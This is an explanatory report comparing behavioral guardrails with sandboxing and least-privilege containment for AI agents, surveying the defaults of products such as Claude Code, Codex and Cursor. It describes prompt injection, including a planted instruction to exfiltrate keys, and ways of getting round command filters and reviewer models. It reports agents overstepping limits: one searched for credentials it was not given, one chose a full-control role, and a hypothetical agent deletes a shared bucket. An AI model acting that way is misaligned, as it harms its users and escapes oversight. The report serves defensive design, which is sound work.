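# Why AI agent builders rely on behavioral guardrails more than least-privilege containment

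## Two ways to limit what an AI agent can do

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a web browser or a company's database. A tool call can delete a database as well as read one, so developers have to decide how to keep an agent from doing harm. One approach is to shape the agent's behavior by training the model well, giving it good instructions and having a second model check its actions before it takes them. The other is to limit what the agent can access and make its actions reversible, so that it can do less damage when it misbehaves.

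Some security researchers think the field relies too heavily on behavioral guardrails. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) complain that most of the literature on agent safety comes from the AI side and lacks the guarantees of systems security. Their complaint is about papers, and some products do use containment. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs by default in a sandbox with network access off, according to the company's *Agent approvals & security*. Evidence is needed to establish whether companies that build agents prefer to work on behavior, and why they would.

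The builder makes the agent product, the deployer runs it, and the user gives it tasks. A lone programmer who installs Codex is both deployer and user. In a large company, the deployer and user are different people with different powers. The builder can train the model and ship a sandbox, but it usually can't control which access keys are left in the deployer's cloud account.

### How an agent acts

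A language model by itself only produces text. The harness, the program around the model, runs the tool calls that the model requests and applies permission rules. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

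Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, works the same way. When told to fix failing tests, it might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The model chooses each step based on the last result, which makes it hard to list in advance the permissions a job will need.

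The harness usually runs with the user's own permissions. Claude Code can run any command the developer could type, including commands that open files unrelated to the task. According to the University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, the agent has no file restrictions by default and can reach protected university data or authentication keys on the computer.

### Judgment and enforcement

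A behavioral guardrail is a safeguard that relies on a model's judgment. Examples include training, instructions in the prompt, and injection detectors, which scan incoming text for planted commands. Another is the reviewer model, a separate model call that allows or blocks a proposed action in place of a human.

Containment limits what an agent can reach or permanently change, regardless of any model's output. The best-known form is the sandbox, an environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine restricts files, processes and network access. Another is the scoped credential, a key or token that works only for particular resources, operations and times. Containment also includes making actions reversible. If the system stages changes, saves snapshots or delays deletions, someone can undo what the agent did.

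With an approval prompt, the harness pauses and asks the user to allow one proposed action. The safeguard is the user's judgment, so approval prompts fit neither description. This safeguard weakens with approval fatigue, the decline in users' attention as they answer more prompts. Claude Code and Codex also offer a bypass mode, in which the agent acts without approval prompts and often without a sandbox. In Codex, the full version combines a policy of never asking for approval with a sandbox setting that OpenAI named "danger-full-access".

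A reviewer model is a behavioral guardrail, even though it is separate from the acting model and the harness enforces its verdict mechanically, because the verdict is still a model's guess about whether an action is safe and wanted. When OpenAI's Codex agent needs to go beyond its sandbox, a setting determines whether the user or a reviewer agent decides on the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* likewise presents its reviewer as a substitute for a human approver. A reviewer model doesn't get tired, which may matter a great deal, but it can still get the answer wrong.

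A safeguard that depends on judgment can sometimes fail, and how much that matters depends on whether someone is trying to make it fail. Christodorescu and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a memory protection that works only some of the time. A model that correctly denies unauthorized access 99% of the time leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who finds a wording that works can use it again. For an agent's honest errors, 99% may be very good, because nobody is searching for the inputs that produce them.

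Even when the operating system enforces containment, it may not cover all of an agent's tools, and a user or a reviewer model may be able to approve exceptions. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex itself provides, not to tools that the user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for plugging outside services into an agent. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but the agent's own tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages run outside it under permission rules. Anthropic also says that when a sandboxed command first needs a new internet domain, the user gets an approval prompt or, in the mode with a reviewer model, the reviewer checks the request.

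Builders can use both approaches together, as OpenAI's engineers do in their own work. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company requires the sandbox, limits outbound traffic to expected destinations, and adds a reviewer model.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The case for containment is much older than language models. In 1975, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder, set out eight design principles for protecting data on shared machines. The sixth, least privilege, is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main stated purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, so it applies even when there is no attacker. Security courses still teach the principle from the original paper. For example, Levchenko (2017) reproduces the page on his slides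 for *CSE 127*.

On that page, Saltzer and Schroeder also argued for fail-safe defaults, meaning that a system should deny access unless someone has granted it. Their reason was that users complain when a missing permission blocks a legitimate request, while a missing prohibition may go unnoticed because the access succeeds. Likewise, when a reviewer model misses a dangerous action, the action goes through and may go unnoticed.

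Their list ends with psychological acceptability, the requirement that protection be easy to use so that people routinely apply it correctly. For agents, least privilege makes this harder to achieve. An agent that has only the permissions its current task needs must ask for more each time the task changes, and each request takes some of the user's attention. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. Least privilege would let the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the correct permissions change. A developer can declare a phone app's permissions once because the app does a fixed set of things, whereas an agent has no fixed purpose.

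In practice, agents mostly run on what *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls ambient authority, which a program exercises without selecting it. Unix file permissions work this way. When a program asks to open a file, it presents no credential for that request, and the system checks only whose account the program runs under.

Ambient authority leads to a failure known as the confused deputy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* gives the "nearly true" story behind the name, set at a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write usage statistics in its own system directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records.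 Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler having some authority from its owner and some from whoever ran it, with no way to specify which applied to a given write. He favored giving the program a token for each file that both names the file and authorizes writing to it.

An agent that reads web pages while logged in as its user is in much the same position. Prompt injection is an attempt to divert the agent from the user's task by planting instructions in content it reads. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat it as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted text gains the use of the user's authority. They also stress that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request, a distinction that ordinary logins blur.

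### Causes of harm and the size of the loss

Prompt injection is one of four reasons Anthropic gives for an agent taking a dangerous action. Another is overeagerness, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a credential it happened to find. An agent can also make an honest mistake about what an action will affect, such as by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. Finally, a misaligned model might pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic was not seeing this in practice when it drew up the list in early 2026. Anthropic tuned its reviewer model for overeagerness and honest mistakes because it had real examples of both from internal use.

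Whatever the cause, a simple relation describes what is at stake:

expected loss = probability of a harmful action × damage if it happens

Behavioral guardrails mainly lower the probability that an agent takes a harmful action. If an agent attempts one with probability *a*, and a reviewer model lets through a share *m* of such attempts (its miss rate), the action happens with probability *a* × *m*. Containment mainly reduces the damage by shrinking the blast radius, the most damage an agent could do with the access it has.

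In a hypothetical case, an agent does something harmful in one task out of 1,000, at an average cost of $50,000, so the expected loss is $50 per task. Adding a reviewer with a 10% miss rate reduces that to $5. Without a reviewer, a narrower key that cuts the average damage to $1,000 reduces the expected loss from $50 to $1. Using both reduces it to $0.10.

The two approaches overlap. A sandbox without network access lowers the probability of harm by making uploads impossible, and a reviewer that catches the worst actions more reliably than the mild ones also lowers the average damage. Multiplying probability by damage also leaves out the effect of an attacker, who can raise the probability by finding inputs the guardrail misses. No planted text can get an agent to delete anything with a key that lacks delete permission. But tight limits get in the way of work. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe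 but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs configuring and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation.

### A failing test and a cloud key

A developer might ask an agent to fix a failing test that reads sample data from a cloud storage bucket, which the team's live product also uses. The test fails because its login has expired. The agent searches the laptop for another way in and finds the developer's personal cloud key, which has full administrative rights. It uses the key to access the bucket, finds that the sample data is out of date, and decides to delete the bucket and build a new one.

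The case is invented, but a real agent has made this kind of search. In one example from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens.

A model that has learned through training not to use credentials it wasn't given would stop at the login error and tell the developer. Such training barely burdens the user when it works, but it isn't guaranteed to work. Training about credentials also doesn't help with the bucket, because an agent that mistakes shared data for test data has no reason to hesitate.

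A reviewer model would probably catch the deletion. Anthropic's default rules for its reviewer cover both scanning credential stores for usable tokens and mass deletion of cloud storage. The reviewer might miss the search, because in the early 2026 design the agent's built-in tools for reading and searching files ran without review. Its first check would then come when the agent put the key into a shell command. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorized the action. Here, that would mean treating "fix the test" as permission to rebuild the test's data.

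An approval prompt shows the developer a delete command and the name of a bucket. She refuses if she remembers that the live product depends on the bucket, but the command doesn't show this, and she may already have approved fifty harmless commands that afternoon.

A sandbox's effect depends on its settings. Under Codex's defaults, the agent could read the key but not use it, because its commands have no network access. Claude Code's sandbox, when switched on, lets commands write only in the project folder and a few other places but read nearly the whole computer, so Anthropic stresses that file limits must be paired with network limits. This test, however, needs access to the cloud. Once the developer allows the provider's domain, a filter that works by domain name cannot distinguish downloading sample data from deleting a bucket, because both requests go to that domain.

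If the agent had a scoped key that could only read test data, the cloud provider would reject the delete request even if the model, the reviewer and the tired developer all let it through. But every key within the agent's reach has to be narrow. Giving the agent its own narrow key achieves little if the administrator's key is in the next folder. Someone also has to create the narrow key, which engineers find laborious, and it isn't safe to leave that job to the agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes a case in which the reviewer model caught an agent choosing a role with full control of the account when asked to set up read-only billing access.

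Delayed deletion lets the mistake happen but makes it reversible. If the provider keeps a deleted bucket for thirty days, the team has an outage but can restore the data. The delay has to be on the provider's side because Claude Code's undo function reverses file edits on the laptop but not changes to databases or other remote systems. The agent must also be unable to turn the delay off, which it often could with an administrator's key.

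Now suppose an attacker has planted text in a web page that the agent reads while looking up the error message, and the text tells it to send any keys it finds to an outside address. Training or an injection detector may defeat this. The reviewer model has a fair chance of catching it even without reading the page, because fixing a test doesn't require sending keys anywhere. A sandbox with no network stops a shell command from sending the key, but not necessarily a web-fetching tool that runs outside the sandbox. A scoped key limits what the thief can do with it. Delayed deletion doesn't help against theft. The developer can cancel a stolen key, but she can't take back data already copied with it.

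## What agent products do by default

Builders decide which safeguards an agent has when first installed, so default settings are better evidence of what builders prefer than their public statements are. But a builder may leave out a safeguard it likes if that safeguard fails on many customers' computers.

### Thirty agents at the end of 2025

In the widest survey, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 agents as they stood on December 31, 2025. They used language models to find 95 candidates and kept products that were publicly available, usable without engineering skills, and able to make at least three tool calls on their own. Each product also needed wide public interest or a large or prominent developer. Tools that only write code didn't qualify, but Claude Code and Codex did, because they can do general work through code. The final list has 12 chat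 applications, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms, which companies use to automate business tasks.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields of information for each agent from documentation, websites, demos and published papers, and at least one other annotator reviewed every entry. They counted the safeguards that the builders documented:

- a sandbox or virtual machine: 9 of the 30 agents, mostly developer tools and browser agents
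- limits on tools' permissions and possible actions: 8
- defenses against prompt injection: 7
- no guardrails at all: 9

Of the 13 enterprise platforms, 7 had documented options for setting up guardrails but no documented sandboxing or other containment. An agent can be counted under more than one safeguard.

Almost every agent on the list probably has some behavioral guardrail, while fewer than a third have a documented sandbox. Nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers train them to refuse harmful requests. The counts above leave out this training, the most common behavioral guardrail, because the annotators recorded features of the agent and not of the underlying model. The counts alone don't show a preference for behavioral guardrails, since builders documented sandboxes and limited permissions, both forms of containment, each slightly more often than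 injection defenses.

A study of public documents can't show that a safeguard is missing. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" where they found no information and kept "None" for confirmed absence. They found no information for 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%), compared with 17% of all fields in the index. A company could run its agent in a virtual machine without mentioning it, so the true number of sandboxed agents may be higher than nine. Staufer and colleagues asked the companies for corrections but got substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 agents.

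The documents can also make an agent look safer than it is. The researchers didn't test the safeguards, so they counted a sandbox whether or not it worked well. For platforms where customers build their own agents, they assessed the most capable agent a customer could readily configure, which may not be the one most customers run.

### Six coding agents

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) looked at fewer products in more detail, comparing how six coding harnesses control access to files. A harness can set a policy for its own file tools, filter shell commands by matching their text against a list of rules, and run shell commands in a sandbox.

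| Harness | Sandbox for shell commands | File tools writing inside the project | Default rules for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Opt-in | Ask first | About 150 |
| Codex CLI | On, with fallback | Allowed | 120 |
| OpenCode | None | Allowed | 10 |
| Gemini CLI | Opt-in | Ask first | 75 |
| Cursor | On, with fallback | Allowed | None |
| VS Code Copilot | Opt-in | Ask first | 122 |

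"With fallback" means that the harness offers to rerun a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside. Two of the six harnesses sandbox commands by default, three leave sandboxing up to the user, and OpenCode has no sandbox.

Only the three harnesses with an opt-in sandbox ask before editing project files. Codex and Cursor, which turn the sandbox on by default, let the agent edit these files without asking. This suggests that builders have treated approval prompts and sandboxes as substitutes, but the sample is only six products, and one of them, OpenCode, requires neither for edits inside the project.

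The command filters took a lot of work; VS Code Copilot's rules fill 5,600 lines of code. A filter doesn't depend on a model's judgment, but it is weak containment because it checks the text of a command rather than what the command does. Zed, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, gives the example of a rule that bans git commands, which the agent can get around by writing the same command into a script and running it.

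The sandbox entries for Claude Code, Codex and Cursor still match their builders' documentation from later in 2026. The entry on Claude Code's file edits is out of date because Claude Code no longer asks before making most of them. Cursor has added a reviewer model. The entries for OpenCode, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot date from the study.

### From approval prompts to a reviewer model in Claude Code

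Claude Code has changed its default more than most agent products have. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before changing anything or running a command, apart from a few harmless commands such as one that prints text. Anthropic conceded in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that constant prompts slow developers down and can cause approval fatigue.

Anthropic responded in October 2025 with a sandbox for shell commands. The sandbox limited what commands could reach, so most could now run without a permission prompt. Anthropic released the sandbox code openly and encouraged other builders to use it in their agents. In Claude Code, the sandbox was optional and, according to Anthropic, still off by default a year later.

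In March 2026 Anthropic added auto mode, in which a reviewer model replaces most approval prompts. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026, after tests in which the reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than people did. At first Anthropic left it optional for enterprise customers and for users who access Claude Code through a cloud provider, so that administrators could review the change. By November it was the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan and provider. In late October Anthropic also began making it the default in most other Claude apps.

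Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the project without review, except for some protected files. Most other actions go to the reviewer, unless a rule the user wrote already settles them. By default, Anthropic has the reviewer block production deployments and changes that grant someone new permissions, among many other actions. The reviewer allows the agent to push code to the project's main branch, or to read a project's stored credentials and send them to the service they belong to. These defaults are judgments about what users normally want. Giving the agent a key without permission to push would instead stop every push, including the ones the user wanted.

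Users can also state limits in conversation. If a user tells the agent not to push, the reviewer blocks pushes it would otherwise allow. But the reviewer finds these limits by rereading the conversation at each check, so a limit can be lost when the harness shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule to anyone who needs a hard guarantee.

Some sessions start with approval prompts instead of auto mode. These include sessions in organizations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law, and scripted runs. Because no one is present to answer prompts during a scripted run, the harness refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for approval in advance. In both cases, Anthropic went back to its older safeguard and did not turn on the sandbox.

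The sandbox has limits even when a user turns it on. It doesn't work on Windows without a Linux layer. If it can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it, unless a setting makes the program stop instead. This is the opposite of the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to retry it outside, and in auto mode the reviewer, which is also a model, decides whether to allow it. These retries are available unless the user turns them off.

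Anthropic has added one default limit on access. The first time the agent's file tools try to read something outside the project, the harness prompts the user, who can block all such reads from then on. The developer with the cloud key in her home folder might now see a prompt before the file tools open it. If she chooses to keep allowing such reads, the harness doesn't prompt her again.

### Sandboxes that are on from the start

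Codex contains its agent by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent can edit files and run commands in the project folder without asking, but its commands run offline and can write only to that folder and temporary folders. Within the project, the .git folder, which holds the version history, is read-only. If the project folder has no version control, Codex recommends a read-only mode, presumably because mistaken edits would be harder to undo. Web search uses OpenAI's stored index of results by default, which exposes the agent to fewer planted instructions than live pages would.

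By default, the user decides on requests to go beyond the sandbox. The reviewer model, Auto-review, is optional. In the ChatGPT desktop app, Auto-review and full access appear in the menu only after users enable them in the settings, according to OpenAI's *Permission modes*.

OpenAI tightened the Codex sandbox during 2026. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* that the Linux and Windows versions used to allow access to a file when they couldn't determine whether the rules permitted it. Codex now blocks access in that case, as it already did on macOS.

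Cursor, a code editor built around an agent, adopted sandboxing because its users were giving the agent too much access. They could list commands that the agent could run without asking, and some listed a shell, which can run any command. Cursor explains in *Agent Sandboxing* that it could have built much finer lists but chose a sandbox instead. It introduced the sandbox on macOS in version 2.0, for individual paid plans.

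Since May 2026, Cursor's recommended default has combined the two approaches. It runs commands on the user's allowlist immediately and runs other shell commands in the sandbox when they can work there. A reviewer model judges whatever can't use the sandbox, including retries of commands that failed inside it. The reviewer is a small, cheap model, and Cursor's *Run Modes* warns that it can allow calls the user would have blocked.

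Zed's agent has used a sandbox by default since release 1.14. Commands in the sandbox can't change the .git folder, and the agent can't request permission to do so. It can ask the user for permission to write outside the project or use the network, but it has to give a reason. Zed argues that no one has yet found a way to trust an agent to know what its user would want, so a sandbox is the best constraint for now. The company acknowledges that the sandbox covers the terminal and a tool for fetching web pages, but not the agent's editing tool or outside services connected through MCP. An agent could write a harmful build script inside the project, and the script would run with the user's full permissions the next time the user built the program.

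These three products are good evidence against a general preference for behavioral guardrails, but their defaults still fall well short of least privilege. Codex's sandbox lets commands read files anywhere on the computer, according to Vaughan, and Cursor's does much the same. Cursor added an option to limit reads to the project in October 2026 but didn't make it the default. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex users must write a custom profile to block reads of files that hold keys or passwords. The sandbox also has the same limits for every task, whereas least privilege would fit them to each one.

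Cursor's network limits are also loose. Its default list permits connections to nearly a hundred domains so the agent can download packages and tools. The list includes GitHub, where anyone can open an account and store data. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that allowing a domain as broad as github.com can let an attacker get data out. Codex and Zed avoid this by blocking the network entirely, but this causes more interruptions.

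OpenAI also puts model behavior ahead of the sandbox, even though Codex ships with one of the stricter default sandboxes. Bolin (2026) begins *Inside the Codex sandbox* by calling investment in training and alignment the foundation of OpenAI's approach to agent safety, with protections in the harness added to it. The post then describes how Codex enforces limits on files and network access across three operating systems.

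### The retreat from approval prompts

Within three months in 2026, the builders of all three leading coding agents moved away from asking users about each action. Cursor deprecated its "Ask Every Time" mode on May 22. Anthropic replaced prompts with a reviewer on August 14. On August 20, according to Vaughan, OpenAI removed a Codex setting that asked before every command that changed something, even inside the sandbox. Users of all three products can still get similar prompts, but they have to set them up or switch modes.

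The products differ in what comes first once the user steps back:

- Claude Code sends most risky actions to a reviewer, with the sandbox as an extra.
- Cursor tries the sandbox first and sends the remaining actions to a reviewer.
- Codex uses the sandbox and asks the user about exceptions, unless the user has chosen the reviewer.

Builders seem to have the most reason to use reviewers when an agent needs something the sandbox blocks. When OpenAI described Auto-review in April 2026, it argued that a team of agents can't stop every few minutes to wait for permission to open a web page. A strict sandbox produces many permission requests, and if the builder doesn't want the user to answer them, the obvious candidate is another model. Containment can therefore increase the demand for behavioral guardrails, at least while tasks keep needing things that the sandbox blocks.

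### When the builder owns the machine

Coding agents that run on the builder's own servers are contained from the start. Claude Code on the web runs each session in an isolated sandbox and keeps the user's real GitHub credentials outside it. The agent gets a scoped credential instead. A separate program checks each request before attaching the real token, for example by confirming that the agent is pushing only to the branch set for the task. A hijacked agent could misuse that branch but couldn't steal the token.

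In Codex's cloud version, the machine has network access during setup, along with any secrets it needs to install software. Before the agent starts, Codex removes the secrets and, by default, takes the machine offline. Cursor gives each cloud agent its own machine and never asks the user to approve an action there.

Containment is probably easier on a server because the machine starts empty and the builder adds what the task needs. On a laptop, the builder would have to remove access that programs already use. A company that runs code for many customers also has to isolate them from one another to protect itself. By default, Anthropic contains Claude Code on its own servers but leaves the sandbox off on the user's laptop. These defaults fit this explanation better than they fit a general preference for behavioral guardrails.

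Isolation of this kind can also work on a personal computer, where Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs commands in a virtual machine. But when Claude Code controls the screen to operate other apps, it works on the user's own desktop, and the main limit is a permission prompt for each app.

### Browser, personal and enterprise agents

A sandbox protects less against a browser agent, because much of the damage the agent could do happens on websites. If the agent is logged in to the user's email, it can send messages even from an isolated browser. Limiting the agent's access would require the email service to offer narrower permissions, such as reading without sending, and the builder doesn't control that service.

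Perplexity's Comet browser came closer than any other product in the AI Agent Index to relying on behavioral guardrails alone. Once given a task, it worked without asking for approval, and users had no easy way to steer it. Perplexity had published research on resisting prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no documented sandboxing or other containment. In 2025, security researchers found several ways to inject instructions into Comet, including one that extracted data from connected services.

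OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent also used websites on the user's behalf, but it ran in a virtual computer on OpenAI's servers, with limited network access in its terminal. The hosted computer protected the user's own files. For actions on websites, the safeguards were the model's training and the user's approval, which the agent requested before sensitive steps such as paying. These descriptions date from the end of 2025, and the products may have changed since.

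OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that can run commands directly on its owner's computer. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* describes several settings that control which commands need approval. In one, the agent runs commands from an approved list and asks a person about the rest. In another, a reviewer model checks the rest first and asks a person only when it can't safely approve a command. In a third, the agent runs every command without asking. None of these settings by itself limits what an approved command can reach. When OpenAI runs persistent agents of this type internally, it adds Codex's sandbox, Auto-review, a separate identity for the agent and monitoring. A company with a security team can add such protections, but that is a lot to expect of someone who installs the agent at home.

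Enterprise platforms leave many of the choices to their customers. According to Staufer and colleagues, Salesforce, Zapier and OpenAI's AgentKit generally offer optional guardrail modules and publish little about built-in protections. HubSpot's Breeze agents, which work with a company's sales and customer records, require approval for actions by default. Customers can change this default, and agents that start automatically, for example when a record is updated, can run without approval.

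Breeze also shows why counting sandboxes isn't enough. Its main limits are tool permissions and user roles, the most familiar form of least privilege. Staufer and colleagues call Breeze's restriction to internal databases and company tools a natural sandbox. This restriction limits harm to outsiders, but customer records may be the company's most valuable asset, so the potential damage still depends on how narrowly someone has set the roles.

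Builders therefore rely on behavioral guardrails most in browser agents and in Claude Code on personal computers. Other leading coding agents sandbox by default, cloud versions contain the agent more tightly, and enterprise platforms often rely on permissions that their customers must set. Getting closer to least privilege in these products usually takes extra work by someone other than the builder. The table gives the defaults in late 2026, or at the end of 2025 for browser and enterprise products.

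| Product type | Default safeguard | Who must act to get more containment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on a personal computer | Reviewer model, with the sandbox off | The user turns on the sandbox, or an administrator requires it |
| Codex on a personal computer | Sandbox without network access; the user approves exceptions | The user or administrator restricts which files it can read |
| Cursor on a personal computer | Sandbox with a list of permitted domains; a reviewer model judges exceptions | The user or administrator narrows file access and the domain list |
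| Zed's agent | Sandbox for the terminal and web fetching; the user approves exceptions | The user isolates the tools that the sandbox doesn't cover |
| Cloud coding agents | Separate machine or container | The user or administrator limits network access, secrets and repositories |
| Comet browser | Defenses against prompt injection | The builder adds limits, or the user logs out of sensitive accounts |
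| ChatGPT Agent | Hosted virtual computer; approval for sensitive steps | The user connects fewer accounts |
| OpenClaw | Depends on the permission mode | The person who installs it adds a sandbox and narrower keys |
| Enterprise platforms | Varies; often tool permissions, user roles and optional guardrails | The customer's administrators narrow roles and connections |

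## What browser and phone permission systems show

Browsers, phones and desktop computers ran code from strangers long before AI agents existed. Their makers tried trusting the code's publisher, asking the user for permission and limiting what the code could reach. Their experience shows which safeguards lasted and who paid for them, although the comparison is limited because an agent differs from a web page or a phone app.

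### Chrome's sandbox

In 1996 Microsoft introduced ActiveX, which let a web page install a program in Internet Explorer that ran with all the user's permissions. The main safeguard was a digital signature, which identified the publisher and showed that nobody had altered the program since signing. The user then decided whether to trust the publisher. But a signature doesn't show that a program is free of bugs, and an attacker who found a bug in an honest publisher's program could do anything the user could. In *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, Barth, Jackson and Reis counted 15 flaws Microsoft patched in the year to July 2008 that had let attackers run their own code through Internet Explorer. Four involved ActiveX. Microsoft later left ActiveX out of Edge, its next browser.

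When Google released Chrome in 2008, most browsers ran as one program with the user's permissions, so a bug in the code that decodes images could expose every file on the computer. Chrome took a different approach, and its developers expected it to have such bugs. Chromium's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) calls perfect code "almost impossible" in a project of that size and points out that a browser spends most of its time handling untrusted input.

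The browser has two parts. The rendering engine reads the page, runs its scripts and draws the result. It runs in a sandbox, with a Windows security token that fails almost every permission check. The browser kernel, which has the user's permissions, handles files, the network and the screen. When the rendering engine needs to load another web address, it sends a request to the kernel, which checks it before fetching anything. An attacker who takes over the rendering engine can still only send requests to the kernel.

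To estimate how much this would help, Barth and colleagues sorted 129 flaws that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched over a year. Of the 54 that let an attacker run arbitrary code, 38 (70%) were in parts that Chrome sandboxes. Another 11 were in parts that belong to the kernel, and 8 of those came from poor checks on requests to the operating system. More sandboxing wouldn't have stopped these 8, because the browser has to make such requests at some point.

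This was a retrospective estimate by the sandbox's designers, who concede that counting flaws is an imperfect measure. They also had one real case, a flaw in Chrome's XML parser that they learned about before the browser's first release. It let a malicious page request files from the user's disk. The kernel already blocked those requests, although nobody had known about the flaw when they wrote the kernel. The kernel did still let the page fetch data from other websites.

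### Making the sandbox invisible

Barth and colleagues required existing websites to work in Chrome without changes. Chrome passed 99% of 10,115 compatibility tests, and the team manually checked the 500 most popular sites to fix any incompatibilities.

Earlier research browsers had isolated pages more strictly, which caused practical problems. SubOS separated pages by address, which made it incompatible with many sites. Sites had to publish a list of their addresses to benefit from Tahoma's isolation, and users had to approve every site. VMware offered a version of Firefox that ran inside a virtual machine and couldn't read any of the user's files, even a photo the user wanted to upload.

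Chrome also weakened its containment to stay compatible. Plug-ins such as Flash ran outside the sandbox with the user's full permissions, because their makers had written them to rely on that access. Chrome had an experimental option to sandbox plug-ins, but it could prevent them from updating themselves. Tools connected through MCP are similarly exempt from the Codex sandbox today.

On Windows Vista, Microsoft's Internet Explorer 7 could run in a protected mode that stopped it from writing to the user's files but not from reading them, so an attacker could still steal documents. Codex and Cursor also restrict writing much more than reading.

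### Separating websites from each other

Chrome's first sandbox protected the computer but not the user's online accounts. Pages from different sites could share a rendering engine, so an attacker who took over the engine could read the user's cookies for every site, including the ones that kept the user logged in.

*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Google closed this gap. Chrome now gives each site its own process, a running program that the operating system keeps apart from others, and the kernel blocks a process's requests for another site's data. The work took five years and about 350 contributors, who added or changed 450,000 lines of code. Many pages contain frames from other sites, such as advertisements, so the team had to rebuild features that treated a page as one unit, including printing and text search.

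They measured the cost on the computers of real Windows users, with Site Isolation on for one group and off for another:

- Chrome used 9–13% more memory.
- Pages took at most 2.25% longer to begin appearing.
- Going back or forward to a recent page was slower by up to 28%, though that was a rise from 177 to 227 milliseconds.

Google also had to keep sensitive data from one site out of another site's process without blocking the scripts that sites legitimately share. Many sites label their scripts wrongly, and a filter that trusted the labels would have blocked 20% of responses. Google's filter also inspects the start of each file, and it blocks less than 1%. Users reported about 20 bugs after the launch, none serious enough for Google to turn Site Isolation off. Some browser extension developers had to change their code.

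Google introduced Site Isolation in stages. It first isolated web pages embedded in extensions, which affected about 1% of page loads, and then let companies isolate selected sites. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, isolation became the default for all sites on desktop computers in Chrome 67. On Android, where memory is scarcer, it arrived ten versions later and only for sites that users log into.

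In the six months before Site Isolation launched on desktop, Google received nine reports of bugs that let one site get around the rules separating it from others. In the six months after, it received two, and Site Isolation limited the harm from both. The numbers are small, but Mozilla also chose the design for Firefox. When the rollout began, The Hacker News (2021) quoted a Mozilla engineer who argued that only separate processes could protect memory against attacks like Spectre, which exploit the way processors guess at upcoming work.

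Browser makers first tried to make Spectre attacks harder to carry out. They made the browser's clocks less precise, which hurt legitimate programs, and changed how it compiled scripts, which slowed some tasks by up to 15%. Site Isolation let Google reverse both measures in Chrome. In this case, containment restored features that the other defenses had taken away from website developers, although it often hinders useful work.

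### Android's permission lists

Android isolated apps from the start. Each app runs under its own low-privilege account and by default can open only its own files. An app needs permission to access the user's contacts or location, and Android 2.2 defined 134 such permissions. Developers listed the permissions their app needed. Users saw the list when installing the app and could either accept every permission or cancel.

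The system therefore relied on developers to request only the permissions their apps needed and on users to notice when an app requested more. In *Android Permissions Demystified*, Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) tested the developers with a program that compared the permissions an app requested with those its code could use. They ran it on 940 apps and found that about a third requested more than they needed. They also checked 40 apps by hand and confirmed 17 of the 18 that the program had flagged.

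Among the over-privileged apps whose code the program could fully trace, 56% had one unnecessary permission and 94% had four or fewer. Felt and colleagues concluded that developers were trying to follow least privilege but often failed because the documentation was poor. Android's documentation gave the required permissions for 78 programming functions, while the researchers' tests found 1,259 that required one. Developers guessed from permission names or copied incorrect advice from message boards. Many requested camera access when their app only opened the phone's own camera app, which already had it.

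Some developers may have requested extra permissions early to keep later updates automatic, since Android didn't automatically install an update that requested new permissions. Felt and colleagues didn't measure how often this happened, but anyone who sets up an agent's access and doesn't want to be asked again may be tempted to include extra access from the start.

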